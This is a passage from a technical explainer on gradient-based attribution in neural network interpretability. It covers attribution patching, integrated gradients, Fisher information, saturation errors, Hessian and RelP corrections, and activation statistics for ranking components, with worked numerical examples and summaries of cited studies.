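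In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) found a case like this in a small network trained to read handwritten digits. They picked a neuron that was highly active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the score for "3". When they separated the 16,384 routes from that neuron to the output, they found substantial positive and negative contributions that nearly canceled out.

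### Averaging gradients along a path

A gradient is the slope at one point, which can differ from the average slope over the whole change. In the earlier example of a neuron that computes max(0, a − 1), the gradient at a = 0.5 is zero, although raising a to 3 increases the output by 2. Over that range, the slope is 0 for the first fifth and 1 for the rest, so the average slope is 0.8. Multiplying this by the change in a, which is 2.5, gives the actual change in output, 2.

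*Integrated gradients* uses this average. The method originally scored the inputs of a network, such as pixels or words, and Hanna and colleagues combined it with edge attribution patching to get *EAP-IG*. They blend the clean and corrupted prompts by mixing their token encodings:

blend k = corrupted + (k/m)(clean − corrupted), for k = 1, …, m

They run the model forward and backward on each blend, average the m gradients at the receiving component, and multiply the average by the same activation difference as before. The last blend is the clean prompt, so m = 1 gives ordinary EAP.

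Hanna and colleagues used m = 5 steps after finding that m = 3 already worked about as well. Integrated gradients on images usually needs 20 to 300 steps. They suggest that the method needs fewer here because two matched prompts are much closer together than a photograph and the black image often used as its baseline. They also suggest that finding a good circuit may not require an accurate integral.

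EAP-IG is only loosely an integral for components inside the network, because an activation in a middle layer may change unevenly even though the inputs are blended evenly. Suppose an activation rises by 2 during the first half of the path, where the gradient is 1, and stays constant during the second half, where the gradient is 0. The true contribution is 2 × 1 = 2, but EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 2 by the average gradient of 0.5 and gets 1. Liu and colleagues avoid this error by multiplying the gradient by the activation's rate of change at each point before averaging. The contributions of all the neurons in a layer of a simple feedforward network then add up exactly to the difference in output.

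Another variant blends each layer's activations instead of the prompts. It handles the layers one at a time, so the compute it needs grows with the depth of the model, and Hanna and colleagues found that it did about as well as EAP-IG. They also tried averaging only the clean and corrupted gradients. This takes little compute and is exact whenever M is a quadratic function of the activation. For example, if M = a², moving a from 1 to 3 changes M by 8. The gradients at those two points are 2 and 6, which predict changes of 4 and 12 separately and 8 when averaged. EAP-IG beat this average on only one of their six tasks, so the average seems sensible to try first.

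The table compares the compute needed for one prompt or pair of prompts. Here Δ is a′ − a, and g is the gradient of M.

| Method | Score | Forward passes | Backward passes | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | ‖g‖ | 1 | 1 | Finding where a small nudge would move the output |
| Gradient × activation | a·g | 1 | 1 | Estimating zero ablation on ordinary text |
| Attribution patching | Δ·g | 2 | 1 | Shortlisting heads or neurons with matched prompts |
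| EAP | sender's Δ · receiver's g | 2 | 1 | Shortlisting connections |
| EAP-IG | sender's Δ · receiver's average g | m + 1 | m | Shortlisting connections when the slope varies between the prompts |

### Squared gradients and information

All the scores so far require an output measure that someone has chosen. An analyst may instead want to know how much a component affects the model's predictions as a whole. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when they are identical. If the model gives token y the probability p(y|a), then changing the activation by δ shifts the output distribution by

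KL = Σ p(y|a) [log p(y|a) − log p(y|a + δ)]

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. For a small δ, we can expand log p(y|a + δ) to second order. With ∇ for derivatives with respect to a, this gives

KL ≈ −δᵀ Σ p ∇log p − ½ δᵀ (Σ p ∇²log p) δ

The first sum is zero. Each of its terms p ∇log p equals ∇p, and the probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. For the second sum, the rules of differentiation give

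p ∇²log p = ∇²p − p (∇log p)(∇log p)ᵀ

and the ∇²p terms add up to 0 for the same reason. What remains is

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, with F = Σ p (∇log p)(∇log p)ᵀ

F is the *Fisher information*. When the activation is a single number, F is the average squared gradient of a token's log probability, with each token weighted by the probability the model gives it.

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and the difference between their raw scores grows by 2 for each unit of a. Then F = 2² × p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first token. At p = 0.5, F is 1, and moving a by 0.1 shifts the output by about ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.005 nats. At p = 0.99, F is about 0.04, because a small change in the scores barely changes a probability that close to 1.

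If a varies randomly around its current value with a small variance σ², the mutual information between that variation and the model's output token is about ½Fσ² nats. So F indicates how much of a small disturbance in the component reaches the output.

The derivation also shows why KL divergence is a bad choice of M for attribution patching. The first-order term is zero, so, as Syed and colleagues note, the gradient vanishes for every connection on the unpatched run. EAP-IG can use KL divergence because its gradients come from blended prompts, on which the output already differs from the clean output. An analyst can also score a single activation by the second-order term, ½F(a′ − a)². Estimating F takes one backward pass for each token sampled from the model's own predictions. Using the token that comes next in the text takes less computation but gives a different average.

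A Fisher score is never negative, so it can't separate components that help the right answer from those that hurt it. It also counts every change in the prediction, so in the "Mary" and "John" task, a component that only shifts probability between "the" and "a" could outrank one that affects the names. The logit difference is the better measure for a specific behavior, while Fisher information is more useful when the analyst has no particular answer in mind.

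### Gradient norms during training

People who train networks often plot the size of the gradient in each layer to catch problems. This is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the *weights*. Very small gradients in the early layers mean those layers are barely learning, and very large ones can make training unstable.

It is tempting to interpret a layer with large gradients as an important one, but the size depends on several other things. If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix, the gradient for those weights on one example has norm

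‖gradient for the weights‖ = ‖gradient at the layer's output‖ × ‖x‖

A layer can have a large gradient simply because its inputs are large. A layer with more weights also tends to have a larger total gradient.

Gradients also shrink as a layer finishes learning. Suppose a network has one weight w, its input is 2, the right answer is 6 and the loss is (2w − 6)². At w = 2.9 the gradient is −0.8. At w = 3 the loss and its gradient are both zero, yet setting w to zero would raise the loss to 36. The gradient measures how the loss responds to a small change in the weight, so it can be zero even when the network depends on that weight. In a real network, the gradients of individual examples may remain large while their average over the data is close to zero.

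An analyst can track a component's importance through training by saving copies of the model at intervals and computing attribution scores on each. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) did this with EAP-IG, which is well suited to the task because the number of passes per example doesn't grow with the size of the model.

### Combining scores from many prompts

An analyst usually wants one ranking for a task, so they have to combine scores from many prompts. If a component scores +2 on one prompt and −2 on another, its average score is 0, which estimates its average effect on M. The average of the absolute values is 2, which estimates the typical size of its effect, regardless of direction.

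Kramár and colleagues define a component's true importance as the absolute value of its average effect, but they rank components by the average of the absolute estimates. A component with scores of +2 and −2 therefore has an importance of 0 by their definition but still gets onto the shortlist. They accept this because errors in the estimates could otherwise make an important component's scores cancel. They then patch the highest-ranked components, which reveals any that are unimportant, while a component missing from the shortlist is harder to recover. Nanda also considers missing an important component worse than including an unimportant one when a method is meant for exploration.

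Taking absolute values before averaging prevents noise from cancelling out. A component whose estimates fluctuate between +0.1 and −0.1 keeps a score of 0.1 however many prompts the analyst adds, and it will outrank one that contributes a steady 0.08. Reporting both the signed and absolute averages makes such cases easy to spot.

Analysts can also take the absolute value after averaging, when they sort the scores, but for a different purpose. Hanna and colleagues select connections by absolute score to keep those that lower the model's performance, such as the outputs of the negative name movers. Choosing the highest signed scores would give a circuit that performs better but omits part of what the model does.

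Both kinds of average understate the importance of components that matter on only a few prompts. Kramár and colleagues saw some that responded only to a particular name. If such a component has an effect of 6 on one prompt out of 120 and none on the others, both averages are 0.05.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, count how often each component ranks highly instead of averaging its scores. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top 10% of components by score, then kept the components that made this list on at least half of the prompts. With EAP-IG as the signal and attention heads and MLP blocks as components, this shared set covered a median of 88.6% of a prompt's list, compared with 3.9% for single neurons. An averaged ranking of neurons can therefore appear to describe how a model does a task even when the top neurons differ greatly between prompts.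 Keeping the scores for each prompt takes some storage but lets the analyst check for this.

### From pruning scores to current practice

Gradient scores began as a way to make networks smaller. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), LeCun, Denker and Solla wanted to delete the weights whose removal would increase a trained network's loss the least. Since the average gradient is close to zero at the end of training, they used the second-order term and scored each weight w by ½hw², where h is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. In the one-weight network above, h is 8 and w is 3, so the score is ½ × 8 × 9 = 36, which is exactly the increase in loss from deleting the weight.

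Later pruning methods returned to first-order scores and applied them to activations. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) gives each attention head's output a multiplier from 0 (off) to 1 (on) and scores the head by the average absolute gradient of the loss with respect to that multiplier. By the chain rule, this is the average of |a·∂L/∂a|, the absolute value of gradient times activation, where a is the head's output. Taking the absolute value on each example before averaging prevents positive and negative gradients from cancelling across examples.

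Current methods still multiply an activation difference by a gradient, but they often compute the gradient differently. *Expected gradients* takes the gradient at a random point between the two prompts instead of averaging over fixed steps. *Relevance patching* (RelP) replaces the ordinary gradient with a signal from modified backward rules, which are designed to preserve the total attribution from layer to layer, and it needs only one backward pass. Other methods learn the dials by gradient descent, and one of them, *Matryoshka attribution*, now leads a public benchmark for finding circuits. Its first training step also computes an activation difference multiplied by a gradient, but on a partly masked network.

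The choice among these variants can considerably change which components are selected. Li and Subramani scored the same components on the same prompts with EAP-IG and RelP, and found an average rank correlation of 0.36. For the same task, the two methods' sets of heads and MLP blocks had a Jaccard index of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between the EAP-IG sets for two different tasks.

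## Detecting and correcting errors in gradient scores

Attribution patching scores are always somewhat wrong because the method uses a linear approximation, and transformers contain many nonlinear steps. Their correlations with the effects of patching range from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and a few are negative.

### Measured agreement with patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution patching with activation patching in eight language models. The experiment used 100 pairs of IOI prompts, swapped the two names in the corrupted prompt, and measured the logit difference. Each cell below shows the Pearson correlation with activation patching, for attribution patching on the left and for RelP, the paper's modified method, on the right.

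| Model | Attention outputs | MLP outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.961 / 0.982 | 0.551 / 0.993 | 0.671 / 0.884 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.981 / 0.986 | 0.507 / 0.967 | 0.728 / 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.879 / 0.903 | 0.501 / 0.948 | 0.695 / 0.874 |
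| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.933 / 0.965 | 0.717 / 0.981 | 0.684 / 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.230 / 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.391 / 0.769 |

Attribution patching did well on attention outputs in six of the eight models. It usually did much worse on MLP outputs and the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP layer works as an extension of the token encoding, and the gradient gives a poor estimate of its effect. A single large value can dominate a Pearson correlation, so the correlation of 0.195 for MLP outputs may reflect one badly estimated layer more than a failure across all 12.

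Gradient scores that closely match the effects of patching in one model may not do so in another of the same kind. Wulff and Cangelosi (*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, 2026) studied two robot-control models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They corrupted the instruction in five ways, such as replacing "left" with "right" or deleting the text. They scored the attention output of each layer in the part of the model that generates movements, then patched a selection of those layers to measure the true effects. In GR00T N1.7, the scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.946 and a Spearman correlation of 0.972 with the measured effects. In π0.5, the correlations were 0.089 and 0.097.

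Some of the scores for π0.5 had the wrong sign. When Wulff and Cangelosi reversed the direction words, four layers scored between 0.0002 and 0.0013, but patching them gave effects of roughly −0.05 to −0.35. Leaving out the direction words raised the Spearman correlation only to 0.251. Wulff and Cangelosi attribute the errors to the nonlinear steps between the patched layer and the output. That is plausible, but the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show why one is so much more predictable. They also ran each model at the numerical precision of its released version, so rounding may have distorted very small gradients.

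### Saturation

A component is *saturated* when the output has leveled off, so that a small change to the activation has almost no effect but a large change still has a big one. Suppose

M(a) = 1 − e^(−5a)

and the analyst patches a from 1 to 0. M falls from 0.993 to 0. The gradient is 5e^(−5a), which is only 0.034 at a = 1, so the predicted drop is 0.034, about 3% of the true one.

Patching in the other direction overestimates the effect instead. At a = 0 the gradient is 5, so the predicted rise is 5, about five times the true rise of 0.993. Averaging the gradients at the two ends takes little compute and works for gentle curves, but here it predicts a rise of 2.5, still about two and a half times the true value.

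Attention weights often saturate. An attention head computes a *query* at the current position and a *key* at every position it can attend to, and scores each position by how well its key matches the query. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If a head can attend to two positions and the first scores 6 higher than the second, the first gets a weight of 0.998. If a patch to the query makes the two scores equal, that weight falls to 0.5, a drop of 0.498, but the gradient estimate of the drop is only 0.015.

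Kramár and colleagues designed AtP*, their corrected version of attribution patching, partly for this case. When the patch changes a query or key, AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps that follow. In the example, it would use the true drop of 0.498. AtP* stays fast because recomputing the weights takes far less computation than running the rest of the network.

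The output measure can saturate too, even when every component behaves linearly. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and the right token's logit is 8 higher than the other's. One component contributes all of that difference, so ablating it reduces the difference to 0. The prediction loss rises from 0.0003 to 0.693, but the estimate from its gradient is a rise of only 0.0027, because the loss is nearly flat when the model is almost certain of the right answer. The gradient of the logit difference gives the drop of 8 exactly.

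This probably explains much of the disagreement between gradient scores and ablation effects in McCann (2026), *Polymorphism Is Rotation*. McCann trained five small transformers to track nested brackets until they made almost no errors. McCann scored ten components in each by multiplying the gradient of the loss by the change that would bring the component's activation to its average, then compared the scores with the effects of mean ablation. The Pearson correlations were −0.632, −0.218, −0.194, 0.110 and 0.585. For the six layers of Pythia-70M, the correlation was 0.05.

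McCann attributes the failure to convergence, arguing that gradients near a minimum of the loss are small and noisy, so they can't predict the effect of a large change. But the models that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested had also finished training, and many of their correlations were above 0.9. The failure seems more likely to come from using the loss as the output measure and ablating parts as large as a whole layer than from convergence alone. The negative correlations are only weak evidence that the scores reverse the true order, because with ten components, two unrelated quantities have a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.632 about one time in 20.

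McCann then used integrated gradients, moving one component at a time through 32 points between its average and its normal activation. The correlation rose above 0.9995 in all five models. It had to be high, because the integral of a gradient along a path equals the change in output along that path. The method can confirm that the gradient was the source of the error, but it is not a useful shortcut, because it takes 32 forward and backward passes per component, whereas ablating the component takes one forward pass.

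### Cancellation between direct and indirect effects

A component can affect the output directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, and indirectly, through later components that read the stream. When these effects have opposite signs, a moderate error in one can be large relative to their total.

Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.70 through a later MLP layer, so its true total effect is 0.30. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −0.98, the head's score is 0.02. The estimate overstates the size of the indirect effect by 40%, but the resulting score is a fifteenth of the true total, so the head would be left off most shortlists.

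AtP* handles this with a second change, *GradDrop*. It runs an extra backward pass for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting scores. In a 12-layer model, blocking the MLP's layer gives the head a score of 1.00 and blocking any other layer leaves it at 0.02, so the average is about 0.1. That may be high enough to get the head patched.

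The result no longer estimates the head's net effect, so a component whose direct and indirect effects really cancel will also rank higher. That is acceptable for a shortlist, but not if the score will replace patching. GradDrop also needs more passes as the network gets deeper.

### The Hessian correction

Saturation and cancellation both cause trouble because the slope changes along the way. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate the resulting error from the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, which attribution patching drops:

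true effect − gradient estimate = ½δᵀHδ + remainder

Here δ is the change in activation, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian. H would be far too large to write out for most components, but the formula needs only the product Hδ. An analyst can compute that without building the matrix:

1. Run the model forward and compute the gradient g of M with respect to the activation, keeping the record of how the program computed g.
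2. Calculate the single number g·δ.
3. Run a second backward pass to differentiate that number with respect to the activation, treating δ as fixed. The result is Hδ.
4. Take half the dot product of δ and Hδ, and add it to the gradient estimate.

For the saturated component above, the second derivative at a = 1 is −25e^(−5), or −0.168. Adding half its magnitude, 0.084, raises the predicted drop from 0.034 to 0.118. This is still far below the actual drop of 0.993 because the curve becomes much steeper as a approaches 0.

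The correction works better in smaller steps. With five steps, the analyst computes the gradient and the correction at a = 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, predicts the drop over the next 0.2 each time, and adds up the predictions to get 0.867. For a smooth function, the bound on the remaining error shrinks with the square of the number of steps. However, the Hessian is not always the best use of the computation, because five steps take ten backward passes, and ten ordinary gradients at the midpoints of ten equal steps would give 0.983.

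The size of the correction relative to the original estimate can serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang call this the *reliability score*:

R̃ = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

where Δ̂ is the gradient estimate. A score near 0 suggests that the estimate is accurate, and a score near 1 means that the correction is as large as the estimate itself. In the saturated example R̃ is 0.168/(2 × 0.034) = 2.5. The true error is 28 times the estimate, so the score gives a warning but greatly understates the problem.

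A single step can also make the estimate worse. For the patch from a = 0 to a = 1, the gradient predicts a rise of 5. The second-order term is −12.5, so the corrected estimate is −7.5, which has the wrong sign. R̃ is again 2.5. With five steps, the estimate is 0.786, reasonably close to the true value of 0.993.

### Results of the correction

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on attention heads in models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They used IOI, factual recall, and the Greater-Than task, in which a model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1742 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 42. They measured error as the average absolute error in the scores of the five components with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects across all components.

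| Model and task | Attribution patching | Hessian, one step | Hessian, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% | 3.16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | not run |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
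| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |

On GPT-2 IOI, five steps removed most of the error. On Pythia-410M IOI, a single step more than doubled the error, as in the example that went from 5 to −7.5. Integrated gradients did about as well as the five-step correction with the same number of backward passes. In nine comparisons, Zhang and Wang found seven ties and two small but statistically significant wins for their method.

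The remaining errors on factual recall are puzzling. Zhang and Wang ran integrated gradients on one head at a time, which should converge to the exact effect of patching that head, yet the error in Pythia-410M was still 64%. Too few steps seems an unlikely cause, because on the IOI task in the same model the error was 17.26% with 10 steps and 18.47% with 35. The scores and the patching results may not have measured quite the same thing. The IOI results for GPT-2, Qwen and Llama are better evidence for the correction, because there the errors shrank as the theory predicts.

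For a shortlist, the order of the scores matters more than the size of their errors. On GPT-2 IOI, the one-step correction barely changed the Kendall correlation over all 144 heads, which went from 0.568 to 0.567. But the overlap with the true top 10 rose from 80% to 90%, and with the true top 15 from 93% to 100%.

Much of that improvement came from heads like L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4). Patching ranked it 7th, with an effect of 0.765. Attribution patching gave it 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so an analyst who patched only the top 20 heads by attribution score would have missed it. One correction step raised its score to 0.404 and its rank to 12th. Its reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang suggest.

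Zhang and Wang measured how well that threshold works on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. They counted an estimate as bad if its error was more than 50% of the true effect. The threshold caught 89% of the bad estimates but flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged ones were bad. These figures imply that about 16% of all the estimates were bad, against about 3% of those that passed. An estimate with a low reliability score is therefore unlikely to be bad, but a high score is only a reason to check. In another test on the same model, the threshold flagged only 7% of components, and they don't explain the difference.

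### What the correction costs

The reliability score contains the same product δᵀHδ as the one-step correction, so an analyst who has computed the score already has the correction. Flagging saves work only if a more compute-intensive step follows, such as a five-step correction or a patch.

Patching is often a better choice than correcting a gradient score. Correcting the score of one component in isolation takes at least one extra backward pass. Patching the component takes one forward pass, which uses about half as much compute, and gives the exact effect.

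The Hessian correction can therefore save computation only if it handles many components at once. Zhang and Wang describe a version that does this with two backward passes per prompt, by putting the changes to all the components in δ. But then each component's correction includes its interactions with the others. Suppose M = ab, and the corrupted prompt changes both a and b from 1 to 2. Patching a alone raises M by 1, and the gradient estimate is also 1. The batched correction adds 0.5 because H includes the interaction between a and b, so the corrected score is 1.5 instead of 1.

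The analyst can avoid this problem by giving each component's change a random sign, computing the batched product, and averaging over many draws. The interaction between a and b is added in about half the draws and subtracted in the rest, so it averages out, while each component's own curvature remains. Each draw takes another pass, and strong interactions make the average noisy.

### Changing the backward pass

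RelP avoids the extra passes by changing how the ordinary backward pass treats nonlinear steps. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues took the rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining a network's output in terms of its inputs. They used three changes:

- **Rescaling of the residual stream.** The model divides the stream by a measure of its own size, and RelP treats the divisor as a fixed number.
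- **Activation functions.** Many models use GELU, which multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. RelP treats Φ(x) as a fixed number.
- **Gates.** Some models multiply two activations that both depend on the same input. RelP halves the gradient through the product. If both factors go from 2 to 0, the product falls by 4, but the two gradient terms predict a fall of 8.

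The rescaling rule corrects an extreme error. Doubling the whole residual stream just before the last rescaling leaves the output unchanged, apart from a tiny difference due to a small constant in the divisor. Gradient times activation for the stream at that point is therefore practically zero, although setting the stream to zero would destroy the prediction. The rule treats the divisor as fixed, so the score reflects what the stream contributes.

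RelP's rule for activation functions is exact when the replacement is zero. If x goes from 2 to 0, GELU falls by 1.954. RelP predicts 1.954 and the ordinary gradient predicts 2.170. But if x goes from 2 to 1, GELU falls by 1.113, and the gradient's prediction of 1.085 is closer than RelP's 0.977. So RelP isn't guaranteed to predict the effect of a patch between two ordinary activations more accurately than the gradient. The evidence for RelP is empirical, and it is strong for MLP outputs, where the correlation rose from 0.195 to 0.992 in GPT-2 small and from 0.006 to 0.956 in GPT-2 large.

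The gains were smaller for attention outputs, and in GPT-2 small RelP did slightly worse than the ordinary gradient. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention in any of these tests. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model they tested, RelP's correlations were only 0.549 to 0.622, so an analyst with a model of that size still needs to check the scores against some patches.

They also used RelP to find circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The components were features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into patterns often easier to interpret than neurons. RelP's circuits reproduced the model's behavior about as well as circuits from integrated gradients with ten steps, but RelP needed a tenth as many backward passes.

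### Whether local fixes are enough

Zhang and Wang argue that methods such as AtP* and GIM can't fully solve the problem because they adjust the calculation locally, while most of the error comes from the network downstream of the patched component. As evidence, they compared the second derivative of M with f″, the second derivative of the neuron's own activation function. The two differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). Using ½f″(z)δ² as the correction, where z is the neuron's input, gave errors above 750%.

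This test is unfair to local corrections. The quantity ½f″(z)δ² describes a change in the neuron's output, not in M. Converting one into the other requires multiplying by the gradient of M with respect to the neuron's output, and the formula omits that factor, so a poor match is unsurprising.

Another of their results is a better test. Patching a neuron before its activation function has the same effect as patching it after, so any difference in accuracy between the two gradient estimates must come from that function. The table gives the median error of each estimate.

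| Model | Score computed | Attribution patching | Hessian, one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | before the function | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Pythia-410M | after the function | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B | before the function | 35.4% | 15.6% |
| Pythia-2.8B | after the function | 6.2% | 6.1% |

Most of the error for a typical neuron was therefore local. Scoring the neuron after its activation function was more accurate than scoring it before the function with the Hessian correction, and required no extra computation. The samples of neurons differed in size, but the gap in accuracy is too large for that to matter much.

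The downstream network matters more for other components. An attention head's output has no activation function of its own, so the error in L4H11's score has to arise later in the network. Errors in residual stream scores also have to arise later. Attribution patching had a median error of 45.4% on the residual stream in Pythia-410M, and the one-step correction reduced it to 13.6%. RelP also treats every later rescaling and activation function differently, so its success on MLP outputs doesn't show that correcting only the patched component is enough. Zhang and Wang did not compare their correction with RelP.

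Their comparison with AtP* is hard to interpret. On attention heads in Pythia-410M, they report median errors of 4.4% for attribution patching, 2.9% for AtP* and 1.0% for the Hessian correction. But they wrote their own version of AtP* from the published description, and they describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients where an activation changes region, whereas the original GradDrop blocks each layer in turn. The 2.9% may therefore be weak evidence of how accurate the method of Kramár and colleagues is.

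GIM, a method by Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2026), has a different goal. It modifies the backward pass through softmax to correct for a kind of self-repair. Suppose a head can attend to three positions. Two have a value of 1 and an attention score of 5, and the third has a value and score of 0. The head outputs 0.997. Removing one of the first two positions lowers the output by only 0.003, because nearly all of its attention weight moves to the other. Removing both lowers the output by 0.997.

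The ordinary gradient is tiny here, which correctly predicts the effect of removing one position. But someone looking for a circuit would still want to know that the two positions matter together. GIM removes the part of the gradient that reflects one position compensating for the other. It is designed to find connections that together reproduce the model's behavior, so we should expect it to overstate the effect of removing some components one at a time.

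Zhang and Wang's results for individual heads fit this explanation. GIM had a larger error than attribution patching for the five most important heads on 12 of 13 tasks. On GPT-2 IOI, GIM raised the error from 18.07% to 54.71% and lowered the overlap with the true top five from 87.6% to 74.8%. But for a typical head in Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.6%.

They tested their own correction on MIB, a public benchmark that scores circuits built from connections. The five-step version beat EAP and EAP-IG on both of the benchmark's measures in five of six model-task combinations. They did not test GIM there, so the results don't show which of the two methods finds better circuits. An analyst who plans to patch heads one at a time should avoid GIM, but these results are no reason to reject it for finding circuits.

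### Learning corrections from a few patches

If an analyst can run exact patches on some components, the errors found in their scores may help to correct the scores of the unpatched components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) developed Guided-AP, a method for doing this, in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. Two of them also wrote the paper on the Hessian correction, so the two studies are not independent.

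On a single prompt, the method relies on the errors of many components having the same sign. It takes four steps:

1. Compute attribution scores for all the components, sort them by absolute score and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Patch a small random sample from each group and record each error, the true effect minus the score.
3. Spend the rest of the budget on patching the components with the largest absolute scores.
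4. Add the median error from the random sample to the score of every component that is still unpatched.

Using the median keeps a few extreme errors from distorting the correction. If the sampled errors are −0.04, −0.03, −0.03, −0.02 and 0.50, the median is −0.03 but the mean is 0.076, so correcting by the mean would move most of the scores in the wrong direction.

The sample must be random because the errors of the components with the largest scores are unrepresentative. Zhang and colleagues tried using those components' errors as the correction instead. On IOI in Gemma-2-9B, this nearly doubled the average error compared with no correction.

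With 256 patches per layer, Guided-AP had a lower average error in Gemma-2-9B than patching only the components with the largest scores for the same running time. The error was 17% lower on IOI, 20% lower on subject–verb agreement and 26% lower on factual recall. Guided-AP also had lower errors than the Hessian corrections and integrated gradients at the tested settings.

The more accurate estimates did not produce a better shortlist, since both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. Adding the same number to every unpatched score can't change the order of those scores unless the analyst ranks them by absolute value. The correction mainly helps analysts who need to know the size of many small effects.

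Plain patching is sometimes faster than Guided-AP, depending on the task. On IOI, bringing the total error down to 1% of the total effect required patching 2,416 neurons per layer, which took 16.4 seconds, while Guided-AP reached 0.94% in 2.1 seconds. On subject–verb agreement, patching the 32 neurons with the highest scores was enough and took 0.4 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for Guided-AP.

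Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt. To estimate a head's average effect over a large dataset, an analyst can patch it on a few prompts, calculate the average error of its scores on them, and add that to its average score on the rest. For factual recall, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models. Averaging only the patched effects gave 6 to 15 times as much error, because a few prompts are too small a sample to represent the whole dataset, whereas the scores cover every prompt. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the method becomes worthwhile at 500 to 2,700 prompts.

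Such a correction helps only if it moves the scores in the right direction and by less than twice the true average error. If a head's scores are too low by 0.10 on average, adding 0.15 leaves an error of 0.05, but adding 0.25 leaves an error of 0.15. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, the correction increased the error of the averages by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because they patched each head mainly on prompts where its score was large, and its errors there may not have been typical of its errors on other prompts. Patching each head on randomly chosen prompts would avoid that bias.

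## Ranking components by their activation statistics

Most activation statistics don't require the backward pass or output measure that gradient scores need. The analyst runs the model forward once on each input, records the activations and summarizes them into a score for every component. However, most of these statistics describe only a component's own activations, while its importance also depends on how later layers use them.

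### What each statistic measures

The simplest statistics apply to a unit whose activation is a single number a, with average ā.

| Statistic | Definition | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean size | average absolute activation | The unit is strongly active overall |
| Variance | average of (a − ā)² | The activation differs widely between inputs |
| Firing frequency | share of inputs with a > 0 | The unit is active on most inputs |
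| Kurtosis | average of (a − ā)⁴, divided by variance² | The unit has rare, extreme activations |
| Activation entropy | −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of inputs in each range of activation | The activation is hard to guess in advance |

These can produce quite different rankings. Here are three invented units, with the entropy calculated only from whether the unit is on or off:

| Unit | Activation | Mean size | Variance | Frequency | Kurtosis | Entropy |
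|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 on every input | 5 | 0 | 100% | undefined | 0 bits |
| B | 10 on one input in ten, otherwise 0 | 1 | 9 | 10% | 8.1 | 0.47 bits |
| C | 4 on half the inputs, otherwise 0 | 2 | 4 | 50% | 1 | 1 bit |

Mean size puts A first, variance puts B first and entropy puts C first.

An attention head's *attention entropy* is −Σ w log₂ w, summed over its attention weights w. It is 0 bits when the head attends to a single position and 3 bits when it attends equally to eight. Low entropy may mean that the head attends to a relevant word, but it may also mean that the head attends to the first token regardless of the text. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, classified at least 70% of the heads in some models of 410 million to about a billion parameters as first-token heads.

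Analysts often measure how much a whole layer changes the residual stream, for instance by dividing the length of the vector it adds by the length of the vector it receives. A layer that adds little is a candidate for removal, though a small change can still matter if later layers are sensitive to it.

Two other scores partly account for the weights that follow a component. *Size times weight* multiplies a neuron's average absolute activation by the length of its outgoing weight vector, which gives the typical size of what the neuron writes to the stream. It correctly gives zero to a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. The rescaling of a ReLU neuron's weights that changes its raw gradient does not change this score, but it does change the mean size and variance of the neuron's activation. Pruning methods apply the same idea to single weights, multiplying the size of each weight by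 the typical size of its input activation. *Direct contribution* measures how much of what a component writes points in the direction that raises the output score.

### Constant activations

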